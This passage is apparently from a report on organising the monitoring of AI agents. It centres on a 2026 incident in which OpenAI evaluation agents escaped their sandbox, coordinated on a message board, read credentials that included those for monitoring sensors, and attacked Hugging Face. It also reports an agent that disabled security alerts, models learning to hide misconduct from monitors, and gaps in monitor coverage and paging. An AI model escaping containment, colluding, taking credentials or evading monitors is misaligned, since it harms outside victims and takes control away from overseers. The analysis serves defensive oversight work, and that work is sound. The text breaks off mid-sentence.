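- At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that covers passwords, keys and similar credentials.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine underneath the package server.
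- At 16:48 they created another administrator account.
- At 17:34 an agent solved one of the test's actual challenges.

At 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. It took until July 20 to block new ones completely.

OpenAI still didn't know it was involved in the Hugging Face attack. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because its attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

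| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board, around May 26 | First command on Hugging Face's servers, July 11, 16:07 | About 46 days |
| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | First command on Hugging Face's servers | About 14 days |
| Responders open an incident, July 5, 19:50 | First command on Hugging Face's servers | 5 days 20 hours |
| First command on Hugging Face's servers | Identity alert at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
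| Identity alert at OpenAI | Responders begin to stop the runs, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI gives no clock time for the June alert, so that interval was between 13 days 16 hours and 14 days 16 hours. Either way, there was ample time to act. The interval on July 19 was much shorter, at five and a half hours. That might be a decent response time against a human intruder who works slowly, but these agents had needed less than 13 hours to take over much of another company's infrastructure. They read the secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, so a response in half the time would have come just too late to prevent that.

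It isn't clear what took up the time. Responders had to connect the alert to a particular evaluation and then find all of its active runs. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by type, which suggests that its existing tools were slow or incomplete.

### Knowledge split between teams

Three explanations are each partly true: different teams held different parts of the information, the monitors that look for misalignment were not running on this test, and responders misjudged how serious the activity was. Each explanation accounts for a different part of the timeline.

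The July 7 restart is the part of the incident that split knowledge seems to explain best. OpenAI's shorter account stresses that one team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. If they had known that agents in separate runs were cooperating to get out, they might well have asked for more than a rebuilt server before restarting.

That account's timeline leaves out the June 27 alert, which complicates the diagnosis. The incident responders that day already knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the next response didn't know about it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two responses involved the same staff or the same case system. This second loss of information could have happened inside a single team, for example between two shifts.

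A different placement could have helped with the first loss. If the team that saw the board in May had belonged to the enterprise SOC, or had shared its case system, it would have had one obvious place to report the sighting. With a fully separate AI SOC, someone would have had to decide to tell the enterprise SOC. For the second loss, a searchable case record matters more than who reports to whom. Anyone who searched for the package server on July 5 should have found the June case.

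Knowledge alone might not have been enough, though. The June responders had it and advised letting the run continue.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misalignment. It covered many of the largest training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says the software did not run on the evaluations in this incident. As Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the researchers running the test therefore received no warning that their agents were doing something dangerous.

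This is the best explanation for why conventional tools raised no alarm about the attack between July 8 and July 19, even though the agents discussed it openly for days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is much less warning than the two weeks the port-sweep alert gave, although reasoning monitors on the June runs might have flagged those agents too.

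Moving the team would not have closed this gap by itself. A SOC, an AI SOC or a pair of teams could each have decided not to monitor research tests, since an isolated sandbox may have seemed to need monitoring least. The security department's own coverage of research systems was also uneven, since OpenAI is only now setting a common baseline for it. It would have helped to have a manager who kept a complete list of the places where agents run and had to explain each one without a monitor. Any of the three arrangements can include such a manager.

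### A misjudged alert

The decision on June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Responders knew about the alert, the cause and the message board, and they had two weeks to act. OpenAI has not explained the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

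One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test. SOCs often receive alerts caused by authorised penetration testers, and an analyst who confirms that a tester is responsible can usually close the case. A human tester has agreed which systems are in scope, and the analyst can phone them. These agents had left the scope of their test, so tracing the activity to ExploitGym explained where it came from but did not mean it was safe.

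OpenAI's leaders also seem to have underestimated the models' real-world cyber capabilities. Brockman, the company's president, writes in *The Defender’s Window* that the incident showed this. If the same misjudgement was common in the company, the on-call staff may have thought the agents were unlikely to get much further.

A network analyst might see a message board on a package server as an oddity, but a specialist in agents who knew that the runs were supposed to be isolated would have recognised it as a failure of the test's design. Co-location would have made it easiest to consult such a specialist, though an integrated team could also have done so by having one on the rota. But a specialist employed by the research department might have preferred to let an informative run continue.

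A clear rule to stop a run whenever agents leave their permitted environment, and to keep it stopped until someone understands why, would have depended less on who was on duty. The evaluations resumed two days after the July 5 incident, so a similar pause in June would have delayed testing by only a couple of days. OpenAI has since begun writing rules for these decisions. The argument for such a rule benefits somewhat from hindsight, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

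### Pressure to keep testing

Another explanation is that OpenAI's executives did not want to slow down. Two employees warned top executives by email months before the attack that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

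An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The New York Times discloses in its story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but says its reporters saw the messages. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving, argues more broadly that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

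If this is right, the monitoring team's authority matters more than its position. Executives who set aside a warning from two employees could also set aside one from an AI SOC, wherever it was placed. DT Next adds that the president and the chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions, so a team inside the security department would have answered to people involved in those decisions. A separate team would have been more independent of them, but only if it could stop a test without first getting them to agree on the release date.

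According to the technical report, the on-call staff "advised" on June 27 that stopping was not required. That wording may mean that the decision belonged to somebody else.

### The alerts that did work

Conventional monitoring produced every alert that OpenAI reports from this period. Hugging Face also detected and contained the agents as it would an ordinary intruder, without access to their reasoning. OpenAI's clean-up was familiar work for any enterprise SOC. Its responders linked the two incidents by working with Hugging Face to compare stolen credentials.

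This is a good argument against separating an AI SOC from the security tools. A team that read only transcripts would have had no monitor on this test and received none of the alerts. OpenAI needed its existing security team to stay involved, whatever else it changed.

The argument has limits, because luck played a part in the last alert. OpenAI says the activity on its own network was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the alert on July 19 would not have fired. OpenAI might then have heard the news from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

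Security tools can also become targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but those credentials might have let them stop it from detecting their activity. A company that relied on that tool alone would then have had no other record of what they did.

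## How do AI developers organise the monitoring of their own agents?

OpenAI had software reading its agents' transcripts well before the attack on Hugging Face, but the software did not run on the test behind the attack. OpenAI has since extended the software and published several accounts of it. These describe the monitors in more detail than the people who respond to them, so readers have to infer the division of labour from small details. Some other large developers appear to have published nothing on the subject.

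### OpenAI's system in March 2026

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI disclosed in March. It covered the coding agents that OpenAI's employees use at work. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the transcript, assigned the session a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious cases to staff. Staff saw only the sessions that the model selected, a restriction that OpenAI defends on privacy grounds.

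In five months the model reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged six or seven a day, or about two per eight-hour shift, which would not keep a round-the-clock team busy.

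Members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed these alerts. Safety and security staff were therefore already working on the same cases four months before the attack, but it's unclear how they divided the work.

One case that Tarre reports suggests why both were useful. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before finding an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that the wording of the agent's standing instructions had encouraged these attempts and rewrote them. Similar incidents afterwards became rarer but did not stop. A security analyst working alone might have closed the case because the agent eventually complied. The useful fix was to the instructions, which a security analyst probably would not normally edit.

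It is hard to tell how much the March system missed. OpenAI said the system had flagged every session that employees reported separately, and others that nobody had noticed. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases.

The system's coverage is also in doubt. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research later tested the monitoring as it stood on July 21, in a pilot exercise that let OpenAI withhold confidential details from publication. They estimated that the system was set up to review only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The two figures are for different months and may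 count different agents, but even the highest outside estimate leaves 6% of traffic unreviewed, 60 times OpenAI's figure.

### One set of monitors with two kinds of investigator

OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after the July incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that the company had concentrated its earlier monitors on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

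NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the four stages that OpenAI's monitoring had by October. In the first, small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, along with a random 5% of the rest. In the second, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. The most advanced training runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to this reviewer. If the reviewer finds a problem, a third-stage agent investigates and can read the rest of the transcript, check what the task was for and reconstruct what happened.

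OpenAI divides the work at this third stage. Security investigators look for events that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or entering a system without permission. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth researching even if it poses no immediate danger. For sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, a fourth stage compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person, while alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring failures.

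These investigators are themselves AI agents. OpenAI has separated two kinds of question, which it could have done with one department or two. The fourth stage also provides a search of earlier incidents, which OpenAI's staff lacked in early July. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board at the time, and such a search might have told them about it, whichever department they worked in.

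OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of an event that could interest both kinds of investigator. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts. In telemetry alone, that might look like an intruder trying to avoid detection. Security staff have to restore the alerts and check whether anything happened while they were off. Someone else has to work out why the model read the instruction so broadly and whether it would do so again.

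Researchers also use the flags to follow a model's development. OpenAI tracks them during reinforcement learning to see whether bad behaviour is emerging or returning, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A security team would normally close an alert once it had contained the harm and repaired the damage, so someone in research has to keep using the record afterwards.

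Training also creates a problem that most SOCs have never faced. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen this happen, and that it therefore leaves the reward unchanged when part of a training run triggers a monitor, and keeps that part in the training. Penalising the behaviour could make later monitoring worse, but a security analyst might see leaving the reward unchanged as ignoring the alert. AI developers therefore have good reason to involve training specialists in the response. The problem matters much less to a company that rents its models and does not train them.

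OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, although the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. Two teams that each ran their own monitors over the same transcripts could pay much of that cost twice. They would save money by sharing the early stages of monitoring and working separately after that, as OpenAI's investigators do.

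Automation also changes what people do. In the accounts department example, an analyst made the first judgement on the alert and then gathered the evidence. At OpenAI, before a person sees a case, software has usually read the transcript and, for sensitive work, checked it against the logs. That should make it easier for a general security analyst to start on an agent case, but the analyst starts from an AI's account of events and must know enough about agents to notice when it is wrong.

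### Who OpenAI alerts, and when

According to OpenAI, the highest-priority alerts went to the safety, security and research teams in August. NDTV Profit reports that by October such alerts were reaching members of the security and training teams, typically within 15 minutes. The difference may be only in wording, since the people who train models could also be called research staff. Otherwise, safety staff may have moved from answering urgent alerts to studying the cases later.

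OpenAI acknowledged in October that it pages responders at any hour only for alerts from its most advanced training runs, because there are too many false alarms to do so for everything it monitors. For most other work, it sends pages only during office hours. Monitors also examine employees' Codex sessions, but paging is turned off for those.

Companies that do not build models have no frontier training runs, and their agents are probably most like the Codex agents that OpenAI's own employees use. Even after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not found a way to page people about such agents without too many false alarms. A company that staffed an AI SOC around the clock for its coding agents would be attempting something that OpenAI, with far more expertise and computing power, was not yet doing.

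OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that it does not routinely pass these cases to its own human reviewers. Where the service supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. The natural first recipient is the customer's enterprise SOC, which would then need someone who understands the alerts.

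### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI has published two results for the October system. For the first, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The starting point of the replay is uncertain. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent reached the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, 88 hours before the first confirmed command on Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after the agent reached the internet would have given over 87 hours of warning. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape or to an earlier stage of the breach, or it may have given a cautious figure. In each case, responders would have had more than a day.

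The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can recognise this attack, but weaker evidence that they would recognise the next one, because OpenAI knew what this attack looked like and uses recorded incidents to test its monitors. The replay also involved no human decisions, and as the June alert showed, an early warning is valuable only if the people who receive it take it seriously.

Paging hours could also affect whether staff respond in time. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, and under the October schedule an alert about an evaluation would presumably wait for office hours. An alert at six on a Tuesday evening would wait 15 hours, until nine the next morning, which still leaves time to act if the breach is 30 hours away. An alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until after the breach. The system can pause some work automatically after a critical alert,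 and OpenAI is developing a further automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. Until that pause covers evaluations, how soon anyone can stop an attack may depend more on the day of the week than on how quickly the system detects it.

The second result comes from a real event in September, when a model reached the live internet during a training run through a misconfiguration in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

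The September response was much faster than the one on July 19, when responders took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the test. The two times aren't directly comparable, since the September time ends when a person started reading and the July time ends when people started shutting things down. The September alert also came from a training run, for which OpenAI allows pages at any hour, and only two months after an incident that had embarrassed the whole company. The September response shows that OpenAI's arrangement can work quickly under favourable conditions.

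Neither result helps much in deciding where the team should sit. Better monitors, wider coverage and faster paging could each have produced the improvement under any of the three arrangements. OpenAI calls the person who answered in September a human responder, which could describe a security analyst or a member of the training team. Useful evidence about placement would include whether that person could understand the case alone, how long it took to bring in someone from the other team, and who decided to pause the training.

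### OpenAI's arrangement by feature

OpenAI's arrangement does not exactly match any of the three types. The table compares its published practice in the second half of 2026 with the five features that distinguish the types.

| Feature | OpenAI's practice | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Senior bodies may review major safety decisions, but it is unclear who manages the people who answer alerts | Unknown |
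| Staff | Security staff and training or research staff receive the same urgent alerts | Co-located |
| Tools | The early monitors are shared, and separate security and alignment investigators follow | Mostly integrated |
| Access to data | Investigating agents can compare transcripts with network logs, but it is unclear which employees can open both | Integrated for the software, unknown for the staff |
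| Authority to act | The teams that receive a critical alert are jointly expected to pause the work if they cannot rule it out, and software can pause some work first | Co-located |

Co-location is the best single description of this arrangement, although the tools are closer together than co-location requires. OpenAI expects the agent to be paused unless someone can show that a critical alert is false, so the agent should at least stop even if the teams are unsure who is handling the alert.

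The reporting line is the hardest feature to judge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These bodies could presumably settle a disagreement between security and research leaders over whether a model is ready, but they are unlikely to be much help when staff disagree about an alert in the middle of the night.

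By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which its frontier models use tools. If its list of those deployments is complete, this closes the coverage gap that the outside researchers had found. Some of these deployments may still lack paging, since the October schedule shows that OpenAI can monitor a workload without having anyone on call for it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also tightened its monitoring in 2026, after its agents accessed live systems. One of the main additions was a real-time classifier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

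This order of events makes placement somewhat less urgent. If the software has already ended the task, a slow handover between two teams delays research but gives the agent no further opportunity to do harm. The person who gets the alert has to decide whether the classifier was right, what needs fixing and whether the work can start again. These questions can often wait until the right specialist is at work. The benefit disappears whenever the classifier misses something, because people then have to find the problem and stop it themselves.

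Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar changes to training. The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and built a version of the classifier for this training, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review, and others pending an improved classifier. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore needed people who understand training to help design a security control.

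For most other internal use of its frontier agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions afterwards. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would help the monitoring team, which may otherwise have nothing to review when an employee starts an agent in an unusual way.

A risk report from Anthropic has separate headings for offline monitoring of Claude Code (its coding agent), security monitoring, checks on proposed code changes, and response. These headings could reflect one team with several tools or several teams with one tool each, but they suggest that Anthropic sees the monitoring of agents and ordinary security monitoring as different activities, as OpenAI does with its two kinds of investigator.

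Some of the work falls to people outside both fields. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. The engineers who run the sandboxes are the obvious people to fix these. Anthropic also requires its outside testing partners to verify before each evaluation that the test is isolated, and to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default. When an agent misbehaves on a partner's machines, Anthropic's staff may depend on the partner for telemetry.

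Anthropic's published measures don't specify whether the person who receives the classifier's alert works in security, safety research or engineering. Its tools seem to be at least partly specialised, but the measures are compatible with integrating the AI SOC into the enterprise SOC, co-locating the two or keeping them separate.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published who reviews their internal agents' transcripts, who receives the alerts or how security and safety staff divide the work. GovAI, in a study published after OpenAI's March disclosure, knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring. Microsoft's silence is a little surprising, because it advises customers to form dedicated AI security teams and has surveyed how many of them do.

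The public evidence on where AI developers place their monitoring therefore comes almost entirely from two companies, one of which published much of its account after a serious failure. The other three may still monitor their agents but keep the arrangements private, either to avoid helping attackers or because they have not settled them.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study covered the companies' monitoring as well as the models' capabilities and alignment. METR judged it plausible that AI developers' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work by themselves and nobody knows about it, and that they might have a reason to do so.

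METR states that conclusion for AI companies as a group, so it does not show whether one company's arrangement protected it better than another's. It does help identify which records a monitoring team needs. People who do not know that a group of agents exists are unlikely to be reading its transcripts. They might first notice unexplained computer use or an unrecognised account, which an enterprise SOC already looks for. An AI SOC without access to telemetry showing these signs would struggle to find a rogue deployment, even if its staff were skilled at reading transcripts.

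Developers could make comparisons much easier by publishing a few more numbers. GovAI recommends testing the monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts the developer writes to include harmful actions. The developer would report what share of these reach a human reviewer, what share the reviewers then escalate and how long detection takes. The share that reviewers escalate is the most relevant to placement because it measures the people instead of the software. If a developer gave the same synthetic cases to security analysts, alignment specialists and mixed pairs, it could learn which group was most likely to make the mistake that OpenAI's on-call staff made in June.

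## What happened when other specialist monitoring was merged or kept apart?

Companies had to decide where to put specialist monitoring teams long before they ran AI agents. Factories and power stations watch the machines that run their plant, large employers look for staff who misuse their access, and banks look for fraudulent payments. Much of this work developed outside the enterprise SOC, and many organisations have since tried to connect the two. Each case shares some of the features that make agents difficult for a SOC to handle, such as legitimate access, the need for specialist knowledge, sensitive records or the danger of stopping a running system, though none is an exact match.

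### Office and plant networks

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, run production lines and switch electrical power. Security staff call these systems and related equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in offices.

There are good reasons to monitor OT separately. Disconnecting a suspicious office laptop usually does no worse than annoy an employee, but disconnecting a controller in a chemical plant could halt production or endanger people. OT also has its own communication protocols, which ordinary security software may not be able to parse, and some of the equipment is decades old and may not run that software at all. Plant engineers are the people who know what normal operation looks like, and they usually work for the operations department.

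The main reason to merge IT and operational technology (OT) monitoring is that attackers often reach OT through IT. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) covers a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, which says that over 70% of attacks on OT begin in IT systems. In the past incidents it analysed, the early phase lasted 185 days on average. A team that monitors only OT would miss much of this. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security platforms, concludes that companies should merge their IT and OT SOCs. The figures are a good argument for letting someone see both networks, but two teams with shared records could do that too.

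It is hard to find out how many companies have merged industrial security monitoring into their enterprise SOC, even though SANS has surveyed industrial organisations for years. Security Magazine reported the 2022 results, SANS published a summary of the 2024 results, and *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reported answers from 330 professionals. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at critical infrastructure operators, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

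| Reported by | Survey | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Security Magazine | SANS, 2022 | 83% monitored OT security, and 41% of those used a dedicated OT SOC |
| SANS | SANS, 2024 | 31% had a SOC with industrial capabilities |
| Christopher | SANS, 2025 | 57% had either a joint IT-OT SOC or a parallel OT SOC, and 23% monitored centrally without a SOC |
| Help Net Security | Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 74% had not integrated IT and OT security operations |

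The rise from 31% to 57% in one year is too large to be mostly real growth, so differences in the questions or respondents probably explain much of it. The 57% also combines joint SOCs with parallel ones, which are opposite placements. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, which is more useful here, at most 26% had integrated operations. Joint operations therefore seem to be in the minority, even though vendors have recommended them for years.

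Organisations that had not integrated their monitoring gave two main reasons, incompatible technology and differing priorities between the teams, each cited by 44%. New software can help with the technology, but it won't settle whether a plant should keep running while somebody investigates an alert.

Many companies have ended up with something close to co-location. Half of Christopher's respondents said they had coordinated but separate IT and OT teams. Organisations with at least some view of an attack's whole path, from the first break-in to its effect on the plant, mostly got it from such teams, which used shared systems to collect and correlate logs. Only 13% claimed a full view of that path, and nearly all of these had a SOC in which IT and OT shared detection tools. Both groups mostly relied on shared tools, which separate teams can also use.

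### Detection times and maturity

SANS also asks how quickly organisations detect industrial incidents. In 2022, 56% of respondents said they detected a compromise within 24 hours, up from 51% in 2021. The 2025 figures add up to 49% of incidents detected within 24 hours, and Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports a 2026 share of 41%. The article calls this a drop from more than half, which slightly overstates the decline.

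The drop of eight percentage points may not mean much, because chance alone could easily produce it in samples this small. About 73 organisations had an incident in 2025 (22% of 330 respondents) and about 237 in 2026 (34% of 696). The figures also combine companies with joint SOCs, parallel SOCs and no SOC at all, so they can't show which arrangement detects attacks faster.

Even a direct comparison might mislead, because well-run companies may be more likely to have an industrial SOC. In its 2024 survey, SANS found that organisations using both industrial security standards and threat intelligence detected attacks faster. They typically had industrial SOCs, but they were also more likely to have mapped every external connection to the plant. The 2025 results show a similar pattern in spending. Of the organisations whose SOC covered OT in some form, 47% had invested in threat detection and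 43% in log collection, compared with 32% for each among those without a SOC. If the first group detects attacks sooner, the reason may be its sensors rather than its SOC.

A fair test would compare companies with similar monitoring, or follow one company before and after it merged its specialist monitoring while its tools stayed the same. Without such a test, the best clue comes from the 2024 survey, where the extent of network monitoring was the strongest indicator of detection speed. Only 12% of respondents had extensive monitoring. SANS (2026) found that detection platforms built for industrial systems caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method. Claroty, which sells such platforms, sponsored the 2026 survey. Still, these results suggest that specialist detection tools and wide coverage matter more than how the teams are organised.

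Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that the share of organizations with a full view of both networks was still 13% in 2026. Budget was the most common obstacle to better detection, named by 43%. A company that merges its teams to save money could therefore worsen detection if it also cuts specialist tools.

Staffing is a problem under every arrangement. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay incident response or create severe operational risk. A separate team of two is fragile, and so is a large joint SOC in which only two people understand the plant. When SANS found in 2021 that adoption of OT SOCs had risen by 11% since 2019, Security Magazine argued that these SOCs relieved IT teams of covering both IT and OT systems. That interpretation is plausible, but the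 survey did not measure it.

Specialists can also help without joining the SOC. Christopher reports that organisations that felt fully prepared for future attacks were 66% more likely than others to include field technicians in their exercises. Feeling prepared is a weak measure, and a company that invites technicians probably prepares well in other ways. But technicians know how to run the plant by hand if the computers fail, which security staff usually don't.

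The need for specialist knowledge also applies to agents. So does the argument for seeing both sets of records, because an agent's misbehaviour can appear first in a transcript and later on a server that the SOC watches. The danger of stopping a process applies only to some agents. Most coding agents can stop halfway with little harm beyond lost work, but an agent stopped while moving customer accounts between databases might leave some of them missing from both.

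The technical obstacle to merging OT records, forty-year-old equipment, mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, which run largely on modern computers and cloud services that the SOC already monitors. But industrial machines are easier to judge than a general coding agent, because a machine such as a pump does much the same thing every day. An AI SOC may therefore need less special equipment than an OT SOC but more people who can interpret what they see.

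### Insider-threat hubs

Insider threats are people with legitimate access who harm the organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. In that respect, they are the closest precedent for a misbehaving AI agent.

Suppose an engineer copies 4,000 design files one evening. The SOC's telemetry shows a user opening files that the user has permission to open. The personnel department knows that the engineer resigned that morning, the engineer's manager knows whether any current project needs the files, and the company's lawyers know what the company may search. Each department has a reasonable explanation for what it sees, and the theft becomes apparent only when they share what they know.

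An insider-threat hub is a way to make that comparison. The security, personnel, legal and management departments stay separate, but their staff pool what they know about a case in a restricted file. The hub's members see only what the case requires. Personnel records stay out of the SIEM, where any analyst on shift could look up a colleague's disciplinary history. The SOC still supplies telemetry and can take technical measures such as closing an account.

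The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on insider threat management teams in January 2026. *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency advises organisations to plan how they will use a team, organise it around their needs, carry out the work and keep the team going. The recommended practices include mandatory training, coordinated analysis and response, and a hub to gather, review and analyse information. CISA drew on advice from industry and government partners, so the guidance is informed opinion about good practice and doesn't establish that hubs catch more insiders.

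The hub model fits many agent cases well. In the case of the developer's Mac, the SOC has the network records, the AI specialist can read the transcript and the developer knows what the task was. Lawyers may need to join if the agent read customer data. A hub is also cheap, since its members can have other jobs and meet only when there is a case. For a company with a few agent incidents a year, a hub could make more sense than a permanent second team.

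The main difference between employees and agents is speed. A hub that takes several days to assemble its evidence may still be in time to stop an employee who is working out a month's notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. With agents, someone on duty needs to be able to act before the hub meets.

It is also easier to justify stopping an agent on weak evidence than suspending an employee. A wrongful suspension may damage the person's career and expose the company to a legal claim, whereas wrongly pausing an agent loses some work and the company can restart the agent the next morning. The restrictions on records are more applicable to agents, because transcripts can contain private information about staff and customers even though the agent has no employment rights.

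Another difference is that an insider is one person, while a company may run the same misaligned model in hundreds of agents. The hub would therefore need a member who knows where else the company uses the model.

### Fraud and cybersecurity in banks

Banks have a similar division between security and fraud monitoring. The SOC looks for intruders in the bank's systems, while fraud staff look for suspicious payments, using knowledge of how customers normally spend and how criminals move stolen money. Some banks bring the two together in a fusion centre, where both teams share alerts and work on cases jointly.

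Sharing SOC alerts with a bank's fraud team can help stop some frauds. Suppose criminals trick 30 customers into revealing their passwords. The SOC may notice that 30 accounts have logged in from the same unfamiliar network, but no bank computer has been compromised, so it gives the alert a low priority. An hour later, one of these accounts makes a payment to a new recipient. The amount is ordinary and the password was correct, so the fraud system lets the payment through. If the fraud team had known about the shared network, it could have held payments from all 30 accounts.

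A bank could measure the benefit by recording the time between the first suspicious login and the first held payment, or the value of the fraudulent payments it stopped. Total fraud losses would be a poorer measure, since they also depend on how many criminals attack the bank that year. The problem of maturity also applies here, because a bank that opens a fusion centre may buy better fraud software at the same time. A fall in losses would then be weak evidence that putting the teams together helped.

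Agents resemble the stolen accounts because each action may look legitimate until someone connects it with the others. Banks' practice of holding a payment is also a useful model, since an AI SOC could delay one risky action, such as sending money or deleting a database, while the agent's other work continues. This would avoid some of the danger that makes industrial operators reluctant to stop a process.

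The comparison is weaker for learning from mistakes. Customers complain when money disappears, so a fraud team soon learns of many payments it should have stopped. If an agent quietly exceeds its instructions, there may be no victim to report it. A large bank also has enough suspicious payments to keep a fraud team busy all day, whereas OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced only six or seven moderate alerts a day in early 2026. A permanent joint centre would be harder to justify for so few alerts.

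### How divisions helped CISA's attackers

In CISA's red-team tests, its staff break into an organisation's systems as a real attacker would, sometimes without notice, to see whether the defenders detect them. These tests give more direct evidence than surveys because the attackers know exactly what they did and when.

In 2023 a red team attacked a large US federal agency. It got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email, and eventually took full control of the agency's Windows network. According to CISA, the agency did not appear to be actively investigating the red team's activity until the team told the SOC about the attack after five months.

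The agency's system administrators had noticed odd network behaviour and spent weeks looking into it, but the SOC knew nothing about their investigation. The red team watched the administrators search for its tools and reinstalled the tools elsewhere. The agency's forensics team later wrote an incident report that also left out the administrators' work. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when the leaders of one response did not know what colleagues had already found.

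The agency's divisions caused other problems:

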